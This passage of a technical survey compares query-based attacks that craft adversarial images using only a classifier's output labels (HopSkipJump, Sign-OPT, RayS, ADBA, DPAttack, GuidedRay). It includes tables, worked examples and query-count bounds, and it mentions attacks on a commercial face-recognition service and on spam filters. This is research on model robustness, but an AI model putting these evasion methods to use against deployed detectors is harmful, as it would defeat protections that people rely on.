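| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 / 0.21 / 0.13 | 2.78 / 2.34 / 0.27 | 2.07 / 0.77 / 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 / 0.41 / 0.21 | 7.83 / 5.91 / 0.59 | 8.21 / 4.76 / 1.06 |
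| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 / 2.30 / 0.84 | 36.86 / 31.95 / 2.71 | 33.60 / 13.91 / 5.26 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 / 38.79 / 10.95 | 87.49 / 82.91 / 40.92 | 84.38 / 71.83 / 53.78 |

HopSkipJump had the smaller median perturbation in every row. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its median after 5,000 queries was smaller than Boundary Attack's after 20,000. On ImageNet, its three medians correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 6.4, 1.5 and 0.6 grey levels. The difference between the attacks was largest at 5,000 queries, when Boundary Attack had made little progress, and on MNIST it had almost disappeared by 20,000. This pattern is expected if both attacks eventually reach similar boundary points and differ mainly in how fast they get there.

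The ℓ∞ results look even better for HopSkipJump, but they are less informative than the ℓ2 comparisons because Boundary Attack was designed for the ℓ2 norm. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial images had no colour value changed by more than 8 grey levels. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same success rate. On ImageNet, the median largest change made by HopSkipJump fell from about 15 grey levels at 1,000 queries to 4 at 5,000 and 2 at 20,000.

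Targeted attacks are much harder. On ImageNet, the median perturbation for targeted attacks after 20,000 queries was 13 times that for untargeted attacks, and larger than the untargeted median after only 1,000 queries. The goal is stricter, and Chen and colleagues also point out that the search starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, which may lead it to a poor local minimum.

Li and colleagues later found similar results for *QEBA* when they ran targeted HopSkipJump on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18. The change was below about 8 grey levels for 16% of the pairs after 5,000 queries, 50% after 10,000 and 84% after 20,000. With a limit of about 2.5 grey levels, the shares were 2%, 6% and 28%. When they used the attack to make the Face++ service confuse a woman with a man, the altered picture still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries.

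### How close it comes to attacks with gradients

Chen and colleagues report that targeted HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On that dataset, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack had an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33, while HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 0.41 at 5,000 queries to 0.21 at 20,000. Because this compares averages with medians, HopSkipJump may need more queries than reported to match the white-box attacks.

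Chen and colleagues' claim for ImageNet is weaker. They find that untargeted HopSkipJump needs 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match the average distance of 0.96 reached by Carlini and Wagner's attack, but that average is for a targeted attack, which is a harder task. Targeted HopSkipJump did not match it within 25,000 queries. Later white-box attacks have also surpassed Carlini and Wagner's. In experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the best gradient-based attacks reached untargeted median distances of about 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump's medians after 20,000 queries were 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. These were measured on different images and networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that HopSkipJump gets close to the best known distances on CIFAR-10 and remains several times above them on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues also note that it had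 not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

Other researchers have measured much larger ℓ2 distances for HopSkipJump on ImageNet than the median of 2.30 that Chen and colleagues measured after 5,000 queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports averages of 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000, in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images. Its network, Inception-v4, takes larger images with 268,203 values, which would raise the distance by a third if the change per value stayed the same. Using averages rather than medians also raises the figures. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and the choice of starting image may matter too.

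*Contract And Conquer* (2026) still uses HopSkipJump as a standard for query efficiency, but allows it only about 500 queries per image, enough for three estimates of the normal. The ℓ2 distances were about 49 on a ResNet-50 and 70 on ViT-B, a transformer network. For 224 by 224 pixel images, these are changes of 32 and 46 grey levels, which are easy to see. The attack produced a wrong label every time, but that is easy to do when the changes can be this large.

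*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes needing many queries as a general weakness of attacks that estimate the normal by sampling. The Inception-v4 results suggest that attacks that search over directions instead can overtake them. Sign-OPT, the successor to OPT, had a larger average distance than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries (48.2 against 44.5), but a smaller one after 4,000 (23.3 against 26.3) and 10,000 (8.8 against 11.7).

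## Searching for the direction in which the boundary is nearest

HopSkipJump works its way along the boundary from one point to the next. OPT and Sign-OPT stay at the original image x and turn a ray that starts there, looking for the direction in which the ray meets the boundary soonest. For any direction θ, the ray distance is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which φ(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = +1

If no point on the ray meets the attacker's goal, g(θ) is infinite. The smallest ray distance over all directions is the boundary distance, so minimising g solves the minimum-norm problem. Cheng and colleagues proposed this formulation in 2018, together with the OPT attack. The formulation helps because g usually changes gradually with direction, while the label changes abruptly. The attacker can measure g with several queries, using binary search along the ray.

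### How the ray distance changes with direction

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance D. If c is the cosine of the angle between θ and the boundary normal, then

g(θ) = D / c

A cosine of 0.1 gives a ray ten times as long as the minimum. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.8/√d in magnitude, which makes the ray about 70 times as long as the minimum on CIFAR-10 and about 480 times as long on ImageNet. Half of all directions have a negative cosine, and those rays never meet the boundary.

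Turning a ray slightly towards the normal shortens it more when the angle between them is large. At an angle of 84 degrees, where the cosine is 0.1, the ray is 10D long, with D the distance to the boundary along the normal. Reducing that angle by one degree shortens the ray to 8.5D. At 10 degrees, the same reduction shortens it by only 0.3%. Ray searches therefore tend to progress quickly at first and slowly later, as HopSkipJump does.

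On a curved boundary, g can jump. Suppose the attack succeeds inside a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 3 units from x, and also everywhere beyond a straight line 10 units away in the same direction. A ray that just touches the disc has a ray distance of 2.83. A ray turned very slightly further misses the disc and reaches the line at a distance of 10.6. Bisection can also return a crossing that is not the nearest. On the ray through the centre of the disc, a search between 0 and 12 first tests the point at 6, finds the original label there, and ends at 10, although the ray enters the disc at 2. An attack's estimates of g are therefore upper bounds on the true values.

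### OPT and Sign-OPT

OPT estimates the gradient of g by finite differences. It tilts the ray by a small amount β in a random direction u, measures g again, and uses

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

as an estimate of the gradient, averaged over several tilts. It then turns θ the opposite way. The difficulty is the cost of each value of g. Take a CIFAR-10 image with a ray of length 5 at a cosine of 0.1 to the normal. A random tilt of 0.01 radians typically changes the ray distance by only about 0.007, so the attacker must know both distances to within about 0.001. Bisecting an interval of length 5 that finely takes 12 or 13 queries, and all of them go into one noisy number.

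Sign-OPT, from 2020, checks only whether the boundary is nearer or further along the tilted ray, which takes one query. It tests the point on that ray at the present radius, g(θ). If the attack succeeds there, the boundary on the new ray is no further away than before. If the classifier returns the original label, the boundary is presumably further away, although the ray may instead have already crossed and left a thin successful region. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 tilts, subtracts the sum of the successful ones from the sum of the others, and treats the result as the gradient of g.

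The sum is about as inaccurate as HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary normal, which adds up random directions in the same way. Sign-OPT then turns the ray and measures its new length. The signs don't show how steep g is, so Sign-OPT has to find a suitable step size by trial and error.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports that Sign-OPT overtook HopSkipJump in untargeted attacks on both Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer. In targeted attacks, Sign-OPT's average ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries was smaller than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 (16.3 against 19.5) but larger on Swin (20.0 against 12.8). Sign-OPT seems to get stuck in targeted attacks on Swin, where its distance fell by less than 2 over the last 5,000 queries.

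### ARS-OPT: adding momentum

Sign-OPT uses plain gradient descent, which forgets its earlier steps. ARS-OPT, which the same paper introduces, adds momentum in the manner of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard technique in optimisation. Besides the direction θ, it keeps a second vector m that accumulates past steps. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Mix the two vectors into a look-ahead direction, (1 − α)θ + αm.
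2. At the look-ahead direction, combine q one-query tests into a vector v, as Sign-OPT does, and measure the slope of g along v by a finite difference.
3. Step from the look-ahead direction against the slope to get the new θ, and move m against a rescaled version of the same estimate.

On average, the slope along v recovers only a fraction ρ of the true gradient, where ρ is the mean squared cosine of HopSkipJump's estimate with the same number of probes. Rescaling by 1/ρ makes the estimate correct on average, though still very noisy. With 200 probes, 1/ρ is 24 on CIFAR-10 and about 2,100 for the larger images that Inception-v4 takes.

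The paper proves that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the gap between g(θ) and its minimum is O(1/T²) after T iterations. The corresponding bound for Sign-OPT is O((ln T)/T). The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, where convex means that the value of g at the midpoint of two vectors is never above the average of its values at those vectors.

The ray distance does not meet these assumptions. Its jumps rule out smoothness in general, and it is not convex even when the boundary is flat. For example, if D = 1 and the normal lies along the first axis, then g(θ) = ‖θ‖/θ₁. The ray distance is 1 at (0.1, 0) and 3.16 at (1, 3), but at their midpoint, (0.55, 1.5), it is 2.90, which exceeds the average of 2.08. Convexity fails because g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, and a convex function with that property must be constant wherever it is finite. Holding θ₁ fixed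 would make g convex in this example, but the algorithm doesn't do that.

The guarantee would also be weak at realistic budgets. The bound is the initial gap plus a term for the distance between the starting vector and the best one, all divided by a factor that grows with ρT. If the two free constants in this factor are equal, the factor is (1 + ρT/2)². With 200 tests per iteration, 10,000 queries allow at most 50 iterations, after which the factor on Inception-v4 is only 1.02. It reaches 4 after about 4,200 iterations, or 840,000 queries, so support for momentum has to come from the experiments.

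The table gives average ℓ2 distances on 1,000 ImageNet images after 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 queries. The last column is for PARS-OPT, a variant that also uses two substitute models.

| Network and goal | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | PARS-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 48.2 / 23.3 / 8.8 | 46.6 / 24.2 / 9.3 | 9.9 / 4.4 / 3.1 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 65.2 / 48.3 / 27.5 | 65.5 / 46.6 / 24.0 | 43.9 / 28.2 / 17.2 |
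| Swin, untargeted | 53.4 / 26.4 / 9.9 | 41.9 / 20.0 / 7.2 | 12.7 / 6.1 / 3.2 |
| Swin, targeted | 44.9 / 36.0 / 25.3 | 38.9 / 26.1 / 13.0 | 36.5 / 23.6 / 12.2 |

Momentum made no useful difference in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. It helped most in targeted attacks on Swin, where Sign-OPT got stuck. There ARS-OPT's average after 20,000 queries was 7.0, about a third of Sign-OPT's. This pattern fits the paper's explanation that looking ahead lowers the risk of settling in a local minimum.

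PARS-OPT supplements random directions with directions computed on substitute models, which are networks the attacker owns. On each substitute, the attacker finds the boundary along the current ray and computes the gradient of the score margin there, which is proportional to the gradient of that model's ray distance. This method comes from Prior-OPT, an earlier attack. PARS-OPT makes all the directions perpendicular to one another, then measures on the attacked model how steeply g changes along each substitute direction, so a misleading substitute wastes a few queries but doesn't determine the step.

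In untargeted attacks, the substitutes made far more difference than momentum, but their advantage fades in long targeted runs. After 20,000 targeted queries, the average perturbation was almost the same with substitutes (PARS-OPT) as without them (ARS-OPT), at 12.3 and 12.7 on Inception-v4 and 6.9 and 7.0 on Swin. The choice of substitute also matters. In untargeted attacks on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the average perturbation after 10,000 queries was 24.0 without a substitute, 11.6 with a ResNet-50, 10.6 with a transformer and 8.4 with both.

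### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

To reach a flat boundary, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down. RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu published in 2020, therefore searches only sign directions, in which every entry is +1 or −1. The ray distance g(s) of a sign direction s is the change per pixel, and so the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.

Let f be the lead of the original label over its nearest rival, and let w be the rate at which each pixel reduces that lead. On a flat boundary,

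g(s) = f / (w·s)

if w·s is positive, and otherwise the ray never reaches the boundary. The best choice is s = sign(w), which gives f/‖w‖₁, the same distance as DeepFool's ℓ∞ step.

RayS starts with +1 everywhere. It cuts the list of pixel values into blocks, flips the signs in one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it shortens the ray. After trying every block it halves the block size and begins again. Suppose an image has four pixels, with w = (5, −1, −3, 2) and f = 0.6. The attacker knows neither, and sees only whether each flip shortens the ray:

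| Flip | Resulting direction | w·s | Ray distance | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (+, +, +, +) | 3 | 0.200 | start |
| first half | (−, −, +, +) | −5 | infinite | no |
| second half | (+, +, −, −) | 5 | 0.120 | yes |
| pixel 1 | (−, +, −, −) | −5 | infinite | no |
| pixel 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 7 | 0.086 | yes |
| pixel 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 1 | 0.600 | no |
| pixel 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 11 | 0.055 | yes |

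The final direction is sign(w), the best possible. Flipping the second half corrected pixel 3 but spoiled pixel 4, which a later flip had to restore. Flipping a large block helps only to the extent that its pixels need the same change.

On a flat boundary, flipping the sign of each pixel value once would always find the best direction, but an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. RayS therefore starts with large blocks, which works well if neighbouring pixels mostly need the same sign. The first ten rounds of halving contain 2,046 flips, and reaching single values takes about 18 rounds. In practice RayS stops long before that, when the ray distance falls below the permitted ε or the queries run out, so its success rates are measured at a fixed query budget.

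### ADBA: comparing two directions at a shared radius

When a flip shortens the ray, RayS locates the new boundary by bisection. Reaching an accuracy of 0.001 takes about ten queries, which seems wasteful early on, when the direction is still poor and will soon change. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares two flips without locating the boundary on either ray. It tests both directions at the current radius. If neither succeeds, it discards both. If only one succeeds, it keeps that one. If both succeed, it changes the radius until only one does.

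Suppose the current radius is 0.12 and two flips have ray distances of 0.086 and 0.100. Both succeed at 0.12, both fail at 0.06, and only the better one succeeds at 0.09. ADBA keeps that direction and records 0.09 as its radius after six queries. The recorded radius is an upper bound on the ray distance, so a new direction may beat the old radius and still be slightly worse than the old direction. Wang and colleagues accept this error because checking for it would double the queries and bring little improvement.

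They also show that the best radius to test is the median ray distance, which they estimate beforehand from a sample of attacks. If a share a of the candidate directions have ray distances below the tested radius, and the two distances being compared are independent, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a), which is largest at a = ½. Each attempt at the median radius therefore has an even chance of separating the pair. An attempt takes two queries, so separating a pair takes four queries on average.

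The measured average was 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair with the median rule and 4.3 to 4.8 with the midpoint of the interval. These averages are close to the predicted four partly by coincidence, because they include pairs that ADBA discards after only two queries. The median rule needed up to 18% more iterations, because each one shortened the radius less, but it used 6% to 20% fewer queries in total.

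Wang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with at most 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The table shows success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 25.1% (1,191) | 9.2% (1,387) | 16.2% (2,158) |
| Sign-OPT | 42.5% (1,765) | 22.5% (1,727) | 30.8% (1,969) |
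| HopSkipJump | 29.5% (324) | 12.7% (401) | 18.8% (422) |
| RayS | 100% (295) | 98.8% (721) | 98.8% (414) |
| ADBA, midpoint | 100% (119) | 97.9% (339) | 98.8% (221) |
| ADBA, median | 100% (115) | 99.3% (273) | 99.8% (202) |

The comparison between RayS and ADBA is the most informative, because both flip blocks of signs and differ mainly in how they measure progress. By avoiding bisection, ADBA cut the median number of queries by about half or more.

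The low figures for HopSkipJump are hard to believe. Chen and colleagues found that, on the same type of network, the median of the largest pixel change was only 4 grey levels after 5,000 queries, so well over half of the images should have been within 13 levels. Running the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump and then measuring its largest pixel change could produce rates this low. The table shows that sign directions suit the ℓ∞ norm, but their advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

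### DPAttack: a better first direction

RayS and ADBA both start with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture, and networks are fairly robust to that change. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, derives its starting pattern from the image without any queries. It divides the image into small square blocks, often 8 by 8 pixels, and expresses each block as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For each frequency, it measures the variance of the wave's strength across blocks. It then draws random noise with the same variances, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs.

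The rationale is that networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies in which natural images vary most. The correlation between sensitivity and variation was strong for an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ViT in the colour channels, but less consistent for an adversarially trained network. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in the resulting directions, or about 20 grey levels. The average distance was 0.36 with Gaussian noise, 0.35 with ADBA's version of the all-ones direction and 0.52 with RayS's.

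DPAttack also changes which signs it flips together. Its starting direction consists of runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign. Cutting the image into equal blocks would break up these runs, so DPAttack treats each run as a unit and flips groups of runs. An ImageNet picture has roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size, instead of 150,528 separate values. DPAttack compares two directions much as ADBA does, but when only one of them succeeds, it keeps that direction and compares it with later ones.

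In tests on 200 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, again with a limit of 0.05, the gain was largest at small budgets:

| Queries | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for the version that uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image. With one block size fixed in advance, DPAttack succeeded on 20.5% of the images within five queries. For these images, the starting direction must have been nearly enough by itself.

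At larger query budgets, how well a starting direction works depends on the search that follows, and vice versa. With 500 queries against a ViT, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of the images from the all-ones direction and on 77.0% from DPAttack's start, a difference well within chance for 200 images. From the same DPAttack start, DPAttack's own search succeeded on 85.5%. On an adversarially trained network, DPAttack's start lowered the success rate of ADBA's search from 45.0% to 37.0%, while the full DPAttack method reached 50.5%. Starting near the boundary evidently helps little in the long run if the search's first flips destroy the pattern that made the boundary near.

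### Does sign flipping recover the gradient?

The DPAttack work also offers a theory of why flipping blocks succeeds. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, RayS gradually approximates the sign of the loss gradient, and so the step of the fast gradient sign method. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss and G its largest entry in absolute value. The main theorem states that the final direction s satisfies

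sign(∇L)·s ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G)(1 − ω)

where ω is the accumulated error from choosing blocks that were not the best available. Dividing by d turns the left side into a cosine and ‖∇L‖₁ into the average size of a gradient entry. If the average is a tenth of the largest entry and ω is zero, the guaranteed cosine is 0.1, which means that 55% of the signs are right. Completely random guesses would get 50%.

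The proof assumes that the boundary is locally flat and that ω is small, and the second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion. The argument also has a gap, because it ranks blocks by the sum of their absolute gradient entries, while the change in loss from flipping a block depends on the signed sum, in which opposite entries cancel. In the four-pixel example, the second half has entries of −3 and 2. Flipping it raised w·s by 2, whereas entries of −3 and −2 would have raised it by 10. The paper discusses this cancellation elsewhere, as a weakness of cutting the image into equal blocks.

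The direct measurements are more persuasive. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine between RayS's direction and the true gradient sign rose during the search, and DPAttack's rose faster. The same experiments show that equal blocks are slow because the strongest gradient entries change sign so often. Among the top 2%, the sign changed after about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in transformers, so halving has to continue almost to single pixels before it can set these entries correctly. The paper's proof that its own search is better than equal halving assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

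A search direction that matches the gradient sign in every entry may not give the smallest perturbation. It would reproduce the fast gradient sign method with the best ε for each image, and the nearest point on a curved boundary may lie in another direction. But most attacks on ordinary networks don't need a complete match. The paper cites earlier score-based experiments in which getting the signs of the top 20% to 30% of gradient entries right was enough for success rates above 70%.

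### When most rays miss the target

Sign directions have a serious drawback for targeted attacks. Programs clip pixel values to the permitted range, so the all-ones direction ends in a white picture. This is a convenient starting point for an untargeted attack, because a white picture is unlikely to keep the original label. But a targeted attack needs one particular label out of perhaps 1,000, so g is infinite in most directions, and RayS has no finite distance to reduce until it finds a ray that reaches the target.

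*GuidedRay*, from September 2026, takes its first directions from pictures of the target class. If xₐ is such a picture, the direction is sign(xₐ − x). The picture has the target label, but the ray usually doesn't pass through it, because taking signs discards how far each pixel has to move. In 5,000 trials per dataset, 200 points along each ray were checked for the target label. The table compares how often the label appeared along these rays and along rays based on pictures of other classes.

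| Data and network | Target-class picture | Other picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 10.1% | 0.5% |

Using a picture of the target class raises the chance of success about twentyfold on ImageNet, but nine out of ten such directions still fail. GuidedRay therefore tries many variants of the picture, adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It queries each resulting direction once, at the point on the ray whose ℓ2 distance from x equals the variant's. When a direction succeeds, GuidedRay switches to RayS's block flips.

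The directions tested should differ from one another, because similar ones tend to fail together and testing more of them adds little. On CIFAR-10, sets of 200 very similar directions contained at least one success in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for sets of very different ones, even though the individual directions were almost equally good in both cases, at 38% and 40%.

The paper also reports that 47.2% of the directions taken from ImageNet target pictures pass the one-query test. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% in the table, since a direction that passes the test must reach the target somewhere on its ray. Perhaps the higher figure covers only directions already known to reach it. The measured number of queries needed to find a start fits the lower figure better. Using variants of one target picture, GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet images within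 10,000 queries, while RayS found none. With ten target pictures, GuidedRay found one for 75.1%.

In the complete targeted attack on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03 (about 8 grey levels), GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of images after 1,000 queries and 81.0% after 5,000. RayS reached 14.1% and 38.9%, and HopSkipJump reached 8.7% and 51.8%. On ImageNet, the limit was 0.2 (51 grey levels), which is a plainly visible change. The success rates there after 5,000 queries were 40.2% for GuidedRay, 35.5% for HopSkipJump and zero for RayS.

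The ImageNet success rate of 40.2% is almost as high as the share of images for which GuidedRay found any usable direction, so finding a start is the main obstacle at this generous limit. Additional target pictures therefore helped, and 30 of them raised the success rate to 77.4%. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by starting at a target-class picture, but GuidedRay must search for a start because it uses only sign directions. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where almost any start will do, GuidedRay did about as well as RayS, with success rates of 93.9% and 93.4% respectively after 5,000 queries.

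## How much a label can reveal, and the fewest queries that suffice

HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and RayS use most of their queries to find a direction from success-or-failure answers. Counting the possible answers gives the minimum number of queries any such attack needs if it starts with no information about the direction.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose an attacker at a boundary point wants a direction whose cosine with the boundary normal is at least c. Each query returns φ = +1 or φ = −1, which is at most one bit of information. Even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, k queries have at most 2^k possible answer sequences, so the attack can end with at most 2^k different directions.

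Each of these directions is good enough only if the normal lies in a cap around it on the unit sphere. In d dimensions, the cap covers at most about (1 − c²)^(d/2) of the sphere. If the normal is equally likely to point anywhere, an attack that always succeeds needs enough caps to cover the whole sphere:

2^k · (1 − c²)^(d/2) ≥ 1, so k ≥ (d/2) · log₂(1/(1 − c²))

For a cosine of 0.1, this floor is about 22 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 on ImageNet. An attack that needs to succeed only half the time can save one query.

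A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. Debenedetti and colleagues found that 84% of Boundary Attack's queries returned the original label, and with that split an answer carries at most 0.63 bits. In principle, one label out of 1,000 could carry up to ten bits, but usually only two labels occur close to a boundary point, which limits an answer there to one bit.

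If the boundary is flat, a second argument gives a higher minimum number of queries for rough estimates. Even knowing the exact slopes along k tested directions would give a mean squared cosine of only k/d, and labels give no more information than slopes, however the attacker chooses the queries. Reaching a mean squared cosine of 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, therefore takes at least 31 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet. The two minimums are equal at a cosine of 0.71, where both are d/2. Above that cosine, the counting argument gives the higher minimum.

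### Averaging and guessing compared with the floor

By the cosine formula for orthogonal probes, label averaging in HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT needs about 48 queries on CIFAR-10 and 2,360 on ImageNet to reach the same accuracy. The table compares these numbers with the lower bounds and with the number of random directions needed for a 50% chance that at least one reaches that accuracy. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

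| Queries for a cosine of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from counting answers | 22 | 1,090 |
| Floor for a flat boundary | 31 | 1,505 |
| Label averaging | 48 | 2,360 |
| Random draws, from the size of the cap | 5 × 10⁷ | about 10³³⁰ |
| Random draws, from a published bound | 1.5 × 10¹³ | about 10⁶⁵⁴ |

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* gives the published bound for random sign directions. Under this bound, ln(1/p) · e^(Cdc²) draws suffice, where p is the permitted chance of failure and C is a constant of at least 1. With C = 1 and p = ½, the result for CIFAR-10 is 1.5 × 10¹³ draws. The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is only about 195 and must be a misprint.

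The theorem also needs the normal to be spread over many pixel values, a condition the paper omits. If the normal points along a single pixel value, every sign direction has a cosine of ±1/√d with it. On CIFAR-10 that is ±0.018, so no draw can reach 0.1. With a spread-out normal the bound holds but is very loose, because about 1.4 directions in 100 million have a cosine above 0.1, and 50 million draws give an even chance of finding one.

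Guessing a direction takes many queries because the attacker can predict nearly every answer. On a flat boundary at distance D, a ray whose angle to the normal has cosine 0.1 crosses at 10D, so an attacker who knew D could test each guess with one query at that radius. Almost every test would fail, and each answer would carry less than a millionth of a bit. The main advantage of searching at the boundary is that a random probe there succeeds about half the time, so each answer carries nearly a full bit.

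Label averaging is therefore within about a factor of two of the counting floor, and even closer to the flat-boundary floor. A better way of combining the labels from one batch could save at most about half the queries. Larger savings must come from prior knowledge or from reusing earlier queries. For example, if the attacker knew that the normal on ImageNet lay in a particular subspace of 3,072 dimensions, the floor would fall from 1,090 queries to 22, the same as for CIFAR-10.

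Reusing queries could help because HopSkipJump starts a new average at every boundary point. On ImageNet, the 224 probes in its fifth batch give a cosine of about 0.03 between the estimated and true normals. The 838 probes in its first five batches would together give about 0.06 if the normal were the same at all five points. On a curved boundary the normals differ, so older answers are less useful.

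### Evading a linear filter

The theory of query counts began with spam filters. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, asked when an attacker can find a near-minimal change using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, and looks for a message that gets through with a change within a chosen factor of the smallest possible. The size of a change is measured by a weighted ℓ1 norm, which counts some features more heavily than others.

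Lowd and Meek proved that this is possible for linear classifiers with continuous features. As in DeepFool's ℓ1 step, the lowest-cost change alters only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. Searching for the boundary along each feature reveals the relative weights. For f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and the starting point (4, 2), the boundary is 3.33 away along the first feature and 2.5 away along the second. The weights are inversely proportional to these distances, and the shorter distance is the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches the boundary.

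The method takes about one binary search per feature, or thousands for an image. For a linear classifier, however, it has a guarantee that the attacks on neural networks all lack.

### Convex regions

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the question to classifiers that divide the input space into two regions, at least one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This family includes linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere. The attacker knows that the classifier belongs to this family but not which one it is, and can query any point.

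Suppose the region of inputs that share the original input x's label is convex, and the attacker measures changes in the ℓ1 norm. The points within ℓ1 distance R of x form a shape with 2d corners, where d is the number of features, and each corner changes one feature by R. If all the corners keep the original label, then by convexity so do all the points between them, and R is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If any corner has a different label, R is an upper bound. The attacker can therefore approximate the minimum distance by binary search on R. Labels alone are enough for the lower bound only because the region is convex.

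For a problem the size of CIFAR-10, there are 6,144 corners. If the bounds initially differ by a factor of 1,000, narrowing them to within 1% takes ten rounds, or at most 61,440 queries. Nelson and colleagues save queries by searching several steps along one direction before checking the rest, which lowers the limit to about 49,000. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-minimal result with fewer than d queries, here 3,072. With fewer, the points that kept the original label may all lie in a flat slice of the space. The answers would then be the same whether the original region is wide or so thin that the boundary almost touches x.

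The ℓ2 norm is far worse. To guarantee a result within a factor F of the minimum, the number of queries must be at least

(F² / (F² − 1))^((d−2)/2)

With d = 3,072, this bound is about 10¹⁹² queries for a factor of two and 5 million for a factor of ten. Nelson and colleagues prove the bound by comparing two possible regions for the original class. One is a ball around x, and the other is the same ball with a slice cut off, which brings the boundary closer to x on that side. The attacker can tell them apart only by querying inside the missing slice. Each query rules out slices in only one cap of directions, and covering the sphere with caps takes exponentially many queries.

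The same caps appear in the one-bit floor, but there k queries can distinguish 2^k of them, while here k queries rule out only k. This is because, in this worst case, the attacker can predict every answer from the query's distance to x, so the answers carry no information until a query lands in the slice. The theorem therefore describes how many queries are needed to be certain that no closer point exists. Attacks such as HopSkipJump can finish in thousands of queries because they aren't designed to guarantee this.

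If the attacker wants to reach the convex region, the number of queries needed is again polynomial in d, even in the ℓ2 norm. The attacker samples points from that region with a random walk, finds their centre, and cuts away the part on the far side from x. Each cut removes at least about a third of the volume. The attack takes about d⁵ queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 3 × 10¹⁷ for CIFAR-10, which is impractical despite the polynomial growth.

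Nelson and colleagues also stress that evading a classifier doesn't require reconstructing its boundary. Learning a general convex region can take exponentially many queries even when finding a near-minimal ℓ1 change takes polynomially many. The distinction between evading a classifier and learning it still applies to neural networks, but the query guarantees don't, because a network's decision regions usually aren't convex.

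### When the attacker must learn the whole model

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker who first queries the model and then, with no further access, must produce perturbations for all inputs. This is closer to training a substitute model than to HopSkipJump, which starts afresh for every image. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the training method, but not the training examples. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best possible white-box attack.

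Their main theorem generalises the one-bit argument. Take any fixed rule that assigns a perturbation to every input, and let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers on which one rule can succeed. An attack that succeeds with probability 1 − κ needs at least

log₂((1 − κ) / s)

queries. The proof draws the attack as a tree that branches at each answer, with one rule at the end of each path. After q queries there are at most 2^q rules, each of which works on a share of at most s. A training method whose possible boundaries vary more therefore forces the attacker to ask more questions.

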